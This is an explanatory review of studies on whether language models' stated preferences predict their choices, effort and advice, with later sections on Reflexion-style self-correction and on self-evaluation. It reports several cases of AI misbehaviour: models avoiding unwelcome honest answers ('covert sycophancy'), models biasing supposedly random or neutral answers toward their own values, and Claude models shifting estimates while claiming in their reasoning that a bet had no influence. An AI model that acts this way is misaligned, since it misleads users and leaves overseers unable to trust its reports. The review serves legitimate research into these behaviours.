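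Mazeika's group comes closest to a reply in an appendix on order effects. When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The group argues that this is how models express indifference when they must choose. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders records the $3,000 case as 50–50, and this averaging made the fitted rankings more accurate.

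The example shows that a model can have both a letter bias and sensible preferences. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the letter to signal indifference, because averaging would improve the fit just as much if the bias were a separate habit that determines the answer whenever a preference is weak.

The argument also doesn't account for the ranking of countries. If GPT-4o were indifferent between countries and expressed this by always answering "A", averaging over both orders would give every country the same score. Both research groups averaged this way and still found differences between countries. GPT-4o therefore does favor some countries when forced to choose, though it doesn't report this when it can answer "No preference".

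### What happens when neutral answers are left out

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested neutral options on 24 models and a broader set of questions. It ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in two ways for each model.

For the stated ranking, they asked the model which of two values should generally take priority when the two conflict. For the other ranking, they had the model choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, such as one in which it is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each action had a list of values that supported it. Choosing an action counted as a win for its values and a loss for those behind the alternative. They then ranked the values from these wins and losses using Elo ratings, as in chess.

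Mahajan and colleagues call the choices in the dilemmas "revealed preferences", but the model was only choosing in a described scenario. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects to this use of the term in an earlier study, because the model there was unlikely to believe it faced an actual choice.

The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation that is 0 if the rankings are unrelated and negative if one tends to reverse the other. When both sets of questions forced a choice, agreement varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 405B, ρ was about 0.2.

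They then added two neutral options, "equal" and "depends", to the stated questions. Each model gave a neutral answer in 48% to 100% of these comparisons. The researchers dropped those answers and ranked the values by how often they won the remaining comparisons. Agreement with the forced choices in the dilemmas rose for most models, and Llama 3.1 405B's ρ reached about 0.7.

A likely reason is that a forced answer counts the same whether the model leans slightly or strongly. If it barely favours privacy over creativity, the wording or an option's letter can decide the answer and add noise to the ranking. A neutral option lets the model skip such pairs. Dropping the hardest comparisons will often improve agreement, though, so a ρ of 0.7 shows that the model's firmer stated priorities match its choices in the dilemmas, but provides little evidence about the weaker ones.

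When the dilemmas also offered neutral options, ρ fell to around zero or below for many models. Some of them rarely took a side. If a model answers 98% of 3,000 dilemmas neutrally, only 60 are left to rank 16 values from. Those 60 are also unlikely to be typical, because models tend to take a side when one action is clearly better. A value may then win because it happened to support the better action rather than because the model gives it a high priority.

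Leaving out neutral answers can also distort a ranking. Suppose truthfulness wins 12 of its 15 comparisons and loses 3, while creativity wins 1 and draws 14. If only decisive answers count, creativity scores 100% and ranks above truthfulness, which scores 80%. If a draw counts as half a win, creativity scores 53% and ranks below truthfulness, which still scores 80%.

Mahajan and colleagues left out neutral answers because keeping them would produce too many ties to form a ranking. This means that a ρ near zero doesn't show that a model's choices contradict its stated values, since there may be too few decisive answers to compare. If every answer is neutral, all the values tie and ρ can't be calculated.

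### Indifference or a trained habit?

A neutral answer could mean that the model is indifferent. If GPT-4o values all lives equally, "No preference" is the correct answer to all of Khan and colleagues' questions. The lean in its forced answers doesn't completely rule out indifference, because an indifferent model may still break ties systematically. For instance, it might pick the poorer country because it assumes help is harder to get there.

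A neutral answer could also be a habit that the model learned in training. Developers often train chatbots not to take sides on sensitive questions, such as ones that rank nationalities. On the same dilemmas, Llama models mostly kept choosing an action, while the 8-billion-parameter Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all of them. Such a large gap is probably due more to training than to how evenly balanced the dilemmas were.

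The habit of picking neutral options doesn't extend to every question. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models lists of other agents' preferences, then asked about comparisons that the lists didn't settle. The correct answer was "can't decide", but the models almost never gave it. A model may therefore stay neutral on a sensitive subject but invent an answer to a dry question when it lacks the information to decide.

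"Depends" is different from "no preference". Someone asked whether privacy should generally take priority over truthfulness can reasonably say that it depends, and still have a firm view about each case. Treating "depends" as indifference would hide those views, and forcing a choice would replace them with a general rule that the person doesn't hold.

Improving one of the options would help to separate indifference from a habit of choosing the neutral answer. A tester could keep the neutral option and ask the model to choose between saving one person from Japan and ten from the United States. A model that values all lives equally should choose the ten. One that still answers "No preference" is avoiding the comparison, or doesn't care how many people are saved. Similarly, a model that is indifferent between $3,000 and a car should choose $3,100 over the car. If it stays neutral over a wide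 range of sums, it isn't treating the options as exactly equal in value. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Mahajan and colleagues ran such a test.

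## Do a model's choices predict what it does?

A model's choice between two options might predict which task it takes up when it can decide, how well it does a task, or how it acts when nobody asks it to choose. The choice can predict one of these without predicting the others. For example, an employee who would always rather design posters than file invoices may still file carefully when given the job.

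### Which task the model takes up

In the comparisons in *Utility Engineering*, the model's answer had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, each of 20 models wrote its choice on the first line of its reply and then had to do the task it had picked.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. In another, they chose between two questions, mostly from Quora, and answered the one they chose. In the last, they chose between two jobs from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work tasks. The researchers cut off the replies about jobs after 300 tokens to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

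To rank the questions and jobs, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Thurstonian model, and added a term for position bias:

P(model picks the first option) = σ(β₁ − β₂ + α)

β₁ and β₂ measure how attractive the two options are, α measures the pull of the first position, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Huang's curve. The researchers reported the results on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

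The position term is large for some models. On the Quora questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an α of −284 points, so it would pick the second of two equally attractive questions 84% of the time. If it preferred one question by 100 points, it would pick that question 26% of the time when it came first and 90% when it came second. The fit attributes this difference to position and still recovers the 100-point preference. Llama 3.3 70B's bias on the GDPval jobs was 964 points towards the first option, or odds of 257 to one, so the content of the jobs could make little difference to its choices.

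The length experiment compared three tedious tasks (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) with three creative ones (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. The researchers call this tedium aversion. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, it was stronger in the more capable ones, with a correlation of 0.83. Among the nine that did not reason, the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically significant.

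A model that had learned in training to avoid errors might make the same choices, even if tedium played no part. The tedious tasks have answers that can be wrong, and a longer list gives more chances for error, whereas a metaphor has no correct answer to miss.

In the experiment on questions, models avoided those whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear, such as whether a business plan they love is any good. A high rating on this feature lowered a question's score by 310 points, so models would choose an otherwise similar question over it about 86% of the time. Obscenity lowered the score more, by 463 points. The models themselves had rated the questions on these features, and their ratings agreed only moderately.

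*AI Revealed Preferences* describes models' avoidance of unwelcome answers as "covert sycophancy". The choices don't fully support that description, because they only show which question a model takes when it has an alternative. A user who asks a single awkward question offers no alternative, and the experiment didn't test whether models answer such questions less honestly.

More capable models' choices also formed fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for stated preferences. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67, and −0.60 after the researchers removed the models with strong position biases. On the GDPval jobs, removing those models left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. The evidence that coherence rises with capability is therefore fairly good for short questions but weak for professional work.

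These choices are better evidence than answers about imaginary outcomes, such as being given a kayak, because the model then has to do the task it chose. Few of the choices have an obviously correct answer, so even a model that recognises a test can't easily tell which choice would look good. But the only consequence for the model is having to write some text, and it had no neutral option. The study also didn't compare how well the models did the tasks they tended to choose and the ones they tended to reject, so it can't show whether a model would do worse work when a user assigns a task it would have rejected.

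The researchers also let the models do whatever they liked. Of 400 essays on topics the models chose, 84% were contemplative. When the researchers turned some of these essays into Quora-style questions, nearly every model preferred those questions to real people's, so free behaviour and forced choices agreed in this case. But the models behaved quite differently when they had "free time" with a terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A taste for contemplative essays is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do once it has tools.

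Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety and welfare tests, covers task preferences in its chapter on model welfare. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of that part, the company offered models pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 synthetic ones. The best predictors of a model's choice were how helpful, harmless and difficult the task was. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. It was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that involve complex, independent exploration.

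The LessWrong post *fable and mythos model welfare* discusses the card for the later Claude Mythos 5. That model was more willing than its recent predecessors to choose being more helpful over improving its own circumstances, and its stated reasons included the user's benefit 73% of the time. The stated reason may not be what produced the choice, and Anthropic also trains its models to show a preference for helpful, harmless work.

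Users rarely let a model choose between two tasks, so the closest it usually comes to turning one down is refusing a request. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether refusals follow preferences. They had five models from two unnamed companies compare 72 potential donation recipients in pairs, and ranked the recipients by how often each won. In separate conversations, they asked which of two recipients a user should donate to, and repeated the request until the model answered.

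All five models refused more often when the request involved recipients they ranked low. The rank correlations were between 0.57 and 0.83. No prompt told the models to act on their preferences. The ranking may not have caused the refusals, though. If the low-ranked recipients were more controversial, training to avoid controversy could explain both the low ranks and the refusals.

### How well it works

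If a model has a real preference for an outcome, promising that outcome should improve its work. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted a separate utility ranking for each of seven models on each of four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

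The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition and said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did every task in two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two pieces in each of the 8,400 pairs, in both orders and without seeing the promised outcomes.

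The table shows how often the first-named version won, leaving out ties. It also includes three comparisons that changed something else in the prompt.

| Comparison | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Plain request for effort against no such request | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
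| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

Promising a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the models' work, although they could clearly do better work and the judges could recognise it. Asking for effort added about 66 words to the average failure report and made its proposed remedies more concrete. The promise added fewer than two words.

Several other explanations also failed. Promises that a model ranked further apart did not produce larger differences in quality. Even a promise to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

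The models did write worse entries when winning would fund a harmful cause, so they did not simply ignore what the prompt said about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before judging the entries. In the main experiment, however, even the low-ranked promise involved saving lives in three of the four kinds of outcome. That experiment therefore mostly compared a good outcome with one the model ranked as better, and provides less evidence about outcomes a model opposes.

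Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not act as incentives. Their evidence supports this well for this kind of promise, since the interval allows at most a small effect. It is weaker evidence about outcomes that would really happen, because a model may treat an invented sponsor as an irrelevant detail in the prompt. They also did not test the strongest models available at the time.

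Slama and colleagues found a similar result using yes/no questions with known answers. They asked five models about short passages and told them that a correct answer would help the user win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The differences were tiny. For example, one model's accuracy was 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred.

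On longer tasks that required web searches or breaking into practice computer systems, Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference in any model. They used only ten recipients for each model, so they could have missed a small effect. They suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress preferences when a task involves helping a user. Alternatively, the preferences may be only learned associations, too shallow to affect performance.

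### What it does when nobody asks for a choice

Preferences predicted models' advice much better than they predicted accuracy. When Slama and colleagues asked models which of two recipients a user should donate to, the rankings from the advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' own preferences. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91.

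These figures are less surprising given how similar the questions "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are. A model may prefer a charity because it judges that the charity does more good. The prompt for paired advice also described the decision as subjective, which may have made the models more likely to use their own preferences.

A model's preferences are more worrying when they affect an answer that is supposed to be neutral. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) call this value leakage, and their study is titled *Value Leakage*. In one experiment, models rated 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a group of friends who couldn't agree between two of the activities asked the model to pick one completely at random.

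GPT-5.5's supposedly random picks had a correlation of 0.82 with its ratings across the activities. When the model had access to a clock, which it could have used as a source of random digits, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. A coin-flip tool, which left less room for interpretation, reduced the correlation to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their maximum reasoning setting. The models may partly have picked what they thought would be best for the friends, since ratings of how much the friends would benefit were similar to the models' own preferences.

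In another experiment, a user asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, so a model unaffected by the bet would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Claude models often revised their estimates until they reached the good side, while writing in their reasoning that the bet had no influence.

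Moral values may not explain all of this bias, which was about as strong when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked. Betley and colleagues also inferred the models' values in this experiment from the biased estimates, so the results show that an outcome can influence an answer, but not that a separate set of choices would have predicted the bias.

An exploratory experiment in the same study made that comparison. Models had to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error. The researchers counted how many times each model tried before stopping, and separately asked it to rate a donation to each recipient from 0 to 100. Models tried more times for recipients they rated higher, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With no more than 17 recipients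 per model, a correlation of 0.42 could easily be chance.

Opus and Gemini made the most attempts when they could choose the recipient themselves, more even than when they were told to pay the recipients they tended to choose. In 68% of these free-choice runs, Gemini was still going when the researchers stopped it after 300 turns. Making the choice themselves seems to have made these two models more persistent.

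A model's preferences may affect whether it persists more than how well it writes. After an error, trying again and reporting the problem are both reasonable, so a slight preference can decide between them. A slight preference can also shift the giraffe estimates, because many numbers are defensible. To write a better essay, however, the model would have to do better in many places at once.

The experiments also differed in other ways. In one, the task was to send the money, whereas in Zhou and Ackerman's the outcomes depended on winning a competition and on a sponsor paying. The recipients of the money ranged from UNICEF to the Chinese Communist Party, and a model's approval probably varies more across these than across lives saved in different countries. The two studies also tested different models. Neither varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which explains the different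 results.

The gap between a model's choices and its unprompted behaviour also matters for safety tests. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) concludes that multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge measure what a model knows, not whether it would decline an open request.

### From questionnaires to games

Many real decisions involve several aims at once, such as earning money, treating others fairly and protecting the environment. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared how three open-weight models weighed such aims in standard choice tests and in games. They used fifteen tests, ten of them established in economics and psychology, and described preferences in both settings with the same formula, given here without a scaling constant:

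U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

X is the model's own money, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e are how much money, inequality and the environment count in the model's choices. The altruism parameter a is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's money, so 0 is purely selfish and 0.5 treats both players equally.

In one of the games, players decide how many tokens to contribute to a shared project. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to that player and 0.8 to the partner. For each token contributed, the player loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.8. If a is 0.5 and the other aims don't matter, contributing a token raises U by m(0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.2m. If a is 0, it lowers U by 0.4m, so the player should keep the token.

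All three models had an altruism of about 0.5 in the choice tests but close to zero in all three games. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games. When Abels and colleagues used the test results to predict the last round of each game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted.

A selfish move can also come from poor planning, so the researchers estimated planning errors, random slips and a tendency to repeat moves together with the preferences. Poor planning is an unlikely explanation for the gap because there is nothing left to plan for in the last round. The setting might still explain it, since the partner followed a fixed rule that the prompt disclosed, and the models may have treated it as part of a puzzle rather than as someone to be generous to. Preferences fitted to one game helped predict play in the others, so the models' play was not arbitrary.

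The models could follow other priorities when the prompt described them. Across 23 sets of instructions, such as caring only about one's own money, the intended weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the tests. But the match was sometimes poor. When models were told to care only about the environment, their environmental weight should have been 1, but it averaged 0.42 in a game about sharing a limited resource.

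Questionnaire answers can also predict one comparison correctly and another incorrectly. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described the users of AI systems as either helpful or exploitative towards other people. The copy that had read about exploitative users reported less trust in people, and in a game it sent strangers less money than the copy that had read about helpful users. But it sent more than the original model did. With a second model, OLMo, the distrustful copy sent less than the original, an average of $1.10 out of $10 compared with $2.30.

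## How does Reflexion turn pass or fail into a better attempt?

In most of the studies described so far, a person read the model's choice and drew a conclusion from it. A verdict can also go back to the model so that it can try the task again. A bare "fail" helps little, because it doesn't show what went wrong. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model rereads its failed attempt, works out what went wrong, and writes a note for the next attempt.

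### One attempt after another

Reflexion has three roles, and language models can fill all of them. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator judges the attempt, and a reflection model writes the notes.

1. The actor attempts the task. The record of what it did and saw is called its trajectory.
2. The evaluator returns a verdict on the trajectory.
3. If the verdict is a pass, the loop stops and the attempt becomes the final answer.
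4. If the verdict is a fail, the reflection model reads the trajectory, the verdict and any earlier notes. It then writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do instead.
5. The note goes into a memory that holds only the latest one to three notes, so that the prompt doesn't grow too long.
6. The actor starts the task again with the notes in its prompt.

Reflexion never changes the model's weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts them over thousands of attempts to make actions that led to success more likely, whereas everything a Reflexion agent learns is in its notes. The method therefore needs little compute, and people can read what the agent has learned, but the next attempt is not guaranteed to be better.

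### The mug and the desk lamp

ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in a text-based game. In one task, the agent is in a bedroom with two desks, six drawers and six shelves, and has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It types commands such as "go to desk 1", and the game returns a description of the result.

In the first trial, the agent searched the drawers, then found a mug on desk 1, next to a desk lamp. It picked up the mug but overlooked the lamp and began searching for one. It went to desk 2, which held an alarm clock, a bowl and another mug, but no lamp. The agent nevertheless wrote that it had found the lamp, and tried twice to use it. Nothing happened, and the trial failed.

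The agent wrote in its note that it had failed because it looked for the mug before the lamp. It also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. In the second trial, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp, completing the task in three commands.

The second trial probably went better because the agent knew where the lamp was. The game had shown the lamp's location during the first trial, and the failure prompted the agent to go back and notice it. Shinn and colleagues present the improvement as the correction of a bad plan, but the agent took the mug first in both trials. A note can therefore be useful even if its diagnosis is wrong. Apart from the verdict, though, it can contain only what was in the trajectory or what the model already knew.

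### Where the verdicts came from

ALFWorld signals when a task is complete, but not when an attempt has become hopeless. Reflexion tried two ways to detect hopeless attempts. One was a hand-written rule that ended a trial if the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times in a row, or took more than 30 actions. The other was to have a language model classify the attempt.

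With the hand-written rule, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks in at least one of 12 trials. Restarting doesn't fully account for this result, because the same agent without notes also restarted after each failure, but it stopped improving after six or seven trials and finished about 22 percentage points lower.

For HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator checked whether the agent's answer exactly matched the correct one. On 100 questions, Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39% to 51% when the model did its own Wikipedia searches. Agents that retried without notes corrected none of their first-trial failures.

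Part of Reflexion's gain may come from the answer key, since each "incorrect" rules out an answer. In one published transcript, the model was asked which of two musicians, Jonny Craig and Pete Doherty, had been in more bands. It answered Doherty, and the evaluator marked this wrong, which left Craig as the only other possible answer. On the second attempt, the model counted seven bands for each man but answered Craig, which was correct.

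For programming, the model wrote its own unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with an expected output. It used up to six tests per problem. The researchers filtered out tests with invalid syntax, but a test could still have the wrong expected output. Separate tests, which the model didn't see, determined the final score.

On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4 scored 80.1% with a single attempt and 91.0% with Reflexion. On MBPP, a similar set, its score fell from 80.1% to 77.1% with Reflexion.

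### Why the score fell on MBPP

The model's own tests were much less reliable on MBPP. When they passed, the program was wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP and 1.4% of the time on HumanEval. When they failed, the program was actually right 59% of the time on MBPP and 40% on HumanEval. (These are shares of the verdicts, unlike the false-alarm rate in signal detection, which is a share of the faulty programs.)

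A false pass ends the loop, so the agent submits a wrong program without reflecting on it. The agent can recover from a false fail, because it may identify the test as wrong and keep its program. Shinn and colleagues preferred false fails for this reason, and attributed the poor result on MBPP to false passes.

False passes alone can't explain why Reflexion scores below a single attempt. If a wrong first attempt passes, Reflexion submits the same wrong program that the model would have submitted without it. Apart from chance differences between runs, Reflexion can score lower only by replacing right programs with wrong ones, which happens when a right program gets a false fail and the rewrite breaks it.

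The published error rates give a rough idea of how many programs were at risk. Let a be the accuracy of first attempts, f the share of passes that are wrong, and g the share of fails that are right. The share q of programs that pass then satisfies

a = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)g

For MBPP in Python, 0.80 = 0.837q + 0.59(1 − q), so q is about 0.85. The table shows the same calculation for 100 problems from each set, assuming the error rates hold for first attempts. The last column is for MBPP problems translated into Rust, another programming language.

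| Out of 100 problems | HumanEval, Python | MBPP, Python | MBPP, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and tests pass | 67 | 71 | 51 |
| Wrong, but tests pass | 1 | 14 | 10 |
| Right, but tests fail | 13 | 9 | 20 |
| Wrong, and tests fail | 19 | 6 | 19 |
| Right on the first attempt | 80 | 80 | 71 |
| Right after Reflexion | 91 | 77 | 75 |

On MBPP in Python, 14 of the 20 wrong programs never reached the reflection step, so reflection could correct at most six programs, and it could break nine correct ones. On HumanEval, it could correct up to 19. The Rust results support this explanation. Passes were wrong about as often as in Python (16%), yet the score rose. More of the first attempts were wrong in Rust, and about two-thirds of those failed their tests, so Reflexion could correct more programs.

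### Tests without notes, and notes without tests

Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, testing each version on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% |
| Notes, but no tests | 52% |
| Tests, but no notes | 60% |
| Tests and notes | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already right, so it kept editing and made harmful changes. With tests and no notes, it found errors, but its changes didn't fix them. The results suggest that the agent needs both tests and notes, although an eight-point difference is only four problems out of 50.

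A comparison on HotPotQA provides some more evidence that the notes help. Adding a written reflection to a prompt that already contained the agent's previous attempt raised accuracy by a further eight points.

Reflexion didn't help on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to find a product that fits a customer's request. The researchers stopped after four trials on 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its notes were unhelpful. They concluded that the method can't solve tasks that require a lot of variety and exploration. In the bedroom, the first trial had already revealed where the lamp was, but if the agent's searches in the store never bring up a suitable product, the trajectory may contain nothing useful to put in a note.

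The method also requires a capable model. StarChat-beta, a small open model of the time, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs.

### Reflexion's successors

These results come from GPT-4 and older models, so they are weak evidence of how much current models would gain from the same loop. The idea has since spread widely. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use written feedback to improve an agent, and places Reflexion among those that store lessons from past attempts. Some later methods store more than notes on failures. ExpeL draws lessons by comparing successes with failures, and Voyager saves working skills that the agent can reuse.

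Tayal and colleagues think the success of these methods depends mainly on the quality of the feedback. They also warn that a bad note can cause further mistakes for as long as it stays in memory. Even accurate feedback can lead to a bad note, since a model may read a correct error message but attribute the error to the wrong part of its program. No theory yet predicts when written feedback will help.

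In practice, an agent seldom has an answer key. *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore used reflection only during training. When the agent failed a training task, a second model rewrote the attempt using the verdict, and rewrites that succeeded became training examples. On ALFWorld, a small Llama 2 model completed 8.9% of tasks before training, 37.3% after training on its own successes, and 51.4% when the training also included corrected failures. On HotPotQA, with a larger Llama 2 model, the corrected failures added only two points. Unlike Reflexion, this method changes the model's weights, and the trained agent no longer needs a verdict.

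*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, July 2026) shows the limits of revising a failed attempt. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Moghe and Chin had DeepSeek V3.2 write the rule as a program and ran the program on the example pairs. The pairs work like unit tests whose expected outputs are always right, so a correct program always passes, but a program with the wrong rule can also pass.

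The model solved 15.5% of 400 puzzles when it answered directly. With separate agents to find patterns and write programs, and two guesses per puzzle, it solved 57.5%. Letting the agents revise a failing program accounted for only 0.75 percentage points of that, which could be chance. This was a limited test of revision, since each agent could revise only once, and only if its program fitted at least half the pairs.

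In another version, an agent whose program failed could also request a new search for patterns, which raised the score to 67.25%. This version cost about two and a half times as much per puzzle, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. Still, of the 45 puzzles that only this version solved, 31 were solved by an agent that had requested a new search. Moghe and Chin argue that revision alone often fails because the agent keeps adjusting a program built on the wrong idea. This resembles Reflexion's difficulty with WebShop.

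In one puzzle, an arithmetic rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. All five programs from the simpler system used this rule, as did four of the five from the system with new searches. The fifth agent requested a new search and found the correct geometric rule. The system treated programs with the same answer as one candidate, so its second guess went to the fifth agent's program. A single Reflexion agent that settled on the arithmetic rule would have passed its tests and stopped.

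Wrong verdicts may do less harm when no single verdict ends the work. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) describes a method that improves a dialogue system's prompt using verdicts and written comments on each turn. The researchers deliberately reversed 20%, 40% or 60% of the verdicts, and the method became worse at improving the prompt only at 60%. The comments on individual turns didn't depend on the verdicts, which partly protected the method from these errors. Random errors are also easier to average out than the errors of a model that misunderstands a problem and writes tests that reflect its misunderstanding.

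### Written feedback against a score

Reflexion's evaluator often supplies only a verdict, so the model has to work out what went wrong. Later methods let the evaluator supply more information. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a system's prompt by running the system on a few examples, then giving a model the attempts, their scores and written feedback. The model rewrites the prompt, and GEPA keeps the new version if it scores better on those examples. As in Reflexion, the weights stay fixed.

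The GEPA paper compares GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the model's weights using only a numerical score for each attempt. Across six tasks, Qwen3 8B averaged 54.9% with GEPA and 48.9% with GRPO. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GRPO scored higher on AIME, a mathematics competition, with 38% to GEPA's 32%. That test had only 30 problems, each attempted five times, so the difference amounts to about two problems.

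GEPA's feedback included information that the score didn't. On tasks that required finding documents, it listed the ones the system still had to retrieve. On an instruction-following task, it listed which instructions the response had met and which it had missed. GEPA also differed from GRPO in rewriting prompts rather than training weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much of GEPA's advantage came from the written feedback.

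Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested the effect of feedback more directly. They had Llama 3.1 8B learn from second attempts it made after reading a critique. The model learned less when they replaced the critique with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the model reached 80% with critiques, compared with 37% for ordinary training on scores. On competition mathematics problems, critiques improved on ordinary training by about two points.

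A much larger model, Qwen3 235B, wrote these critiques, so they could contain knowledge that the smaller model lacked. When the actor in Reflexion writes its own notes, it doesn't get this outside knowledge. Written feedback also has limits when the weights stay fixed. In *Feedback Descent* (2025), a judge picks the better of two versions of a text and explains why. A model then uses the explanation to write the next version. This method roughly matched GEPA at improving prompts. But when Song and colleagues tried it on the logic puzzles, Llama scored 5.5%, no better than without it. On story writing, it beat ordinary training that uses scores.

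Reflexion's notes are summaries of failures, and such summaries can also leave out too much. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 improve the program that decides what information a text-classifying model sees. In all three conditions, Claude had the earlier programs and their scores. In two of them, it also received either written summaries of what had happened or the full logs. The table shows the accuracy of the programs it wrote.

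| Information besides programs and scores | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Full logs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

*MoMHa* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another text-classification experiment, where the best accuracy was 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with summaries added and 57.0% with full logs. The paper's likely explanation is that a summary hides which step caused the failure. *EMHO* (2026) tested a related method for agents that navigate an environment. The success rate was 63.3% with scores alone and 76.7% with full logs and a history of earlier changes. These figures come from the tasks used to guide the search, so they may overstate the benefit on new tasks.

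The HotPotQA result, in which a written note added eight points, is consistent with this because the agent had both the note and its previous attempt. In *Meta-Harness*, the summaries replaced the logs. Keeping all the logs is harder on large tasks, because a single evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens of them, far more than fits in a prompt. Claude therefore searched the logs as files and opened the ones it needed, a median of 82 per round in the most demanding experiment.

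## Can a model supply the verdict on its own work?

Reflexion got its verdicts from a game, an answer key or a set of tests. Most tasks have none of these, so developers often ask the model itself whether its answer is right. This takes only another prompt, but the verdict comes from the same model that made any mistakes in the answer.

### The probability of "true"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested the simplest form of self-evaluation on Anthropic's language models. A model first answered a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer in a new prompt, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model gave to "(A)" P(True). If P(True) is well calibrated, about 70% of answers with a P(True) of 0.7 are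 correct.

The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated when the proposed answers came from multiple-choice tests, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. Its own answers were harder to judge, probably because a model's mistakes are answers that it rates as plausible. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) for a model's own answers was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

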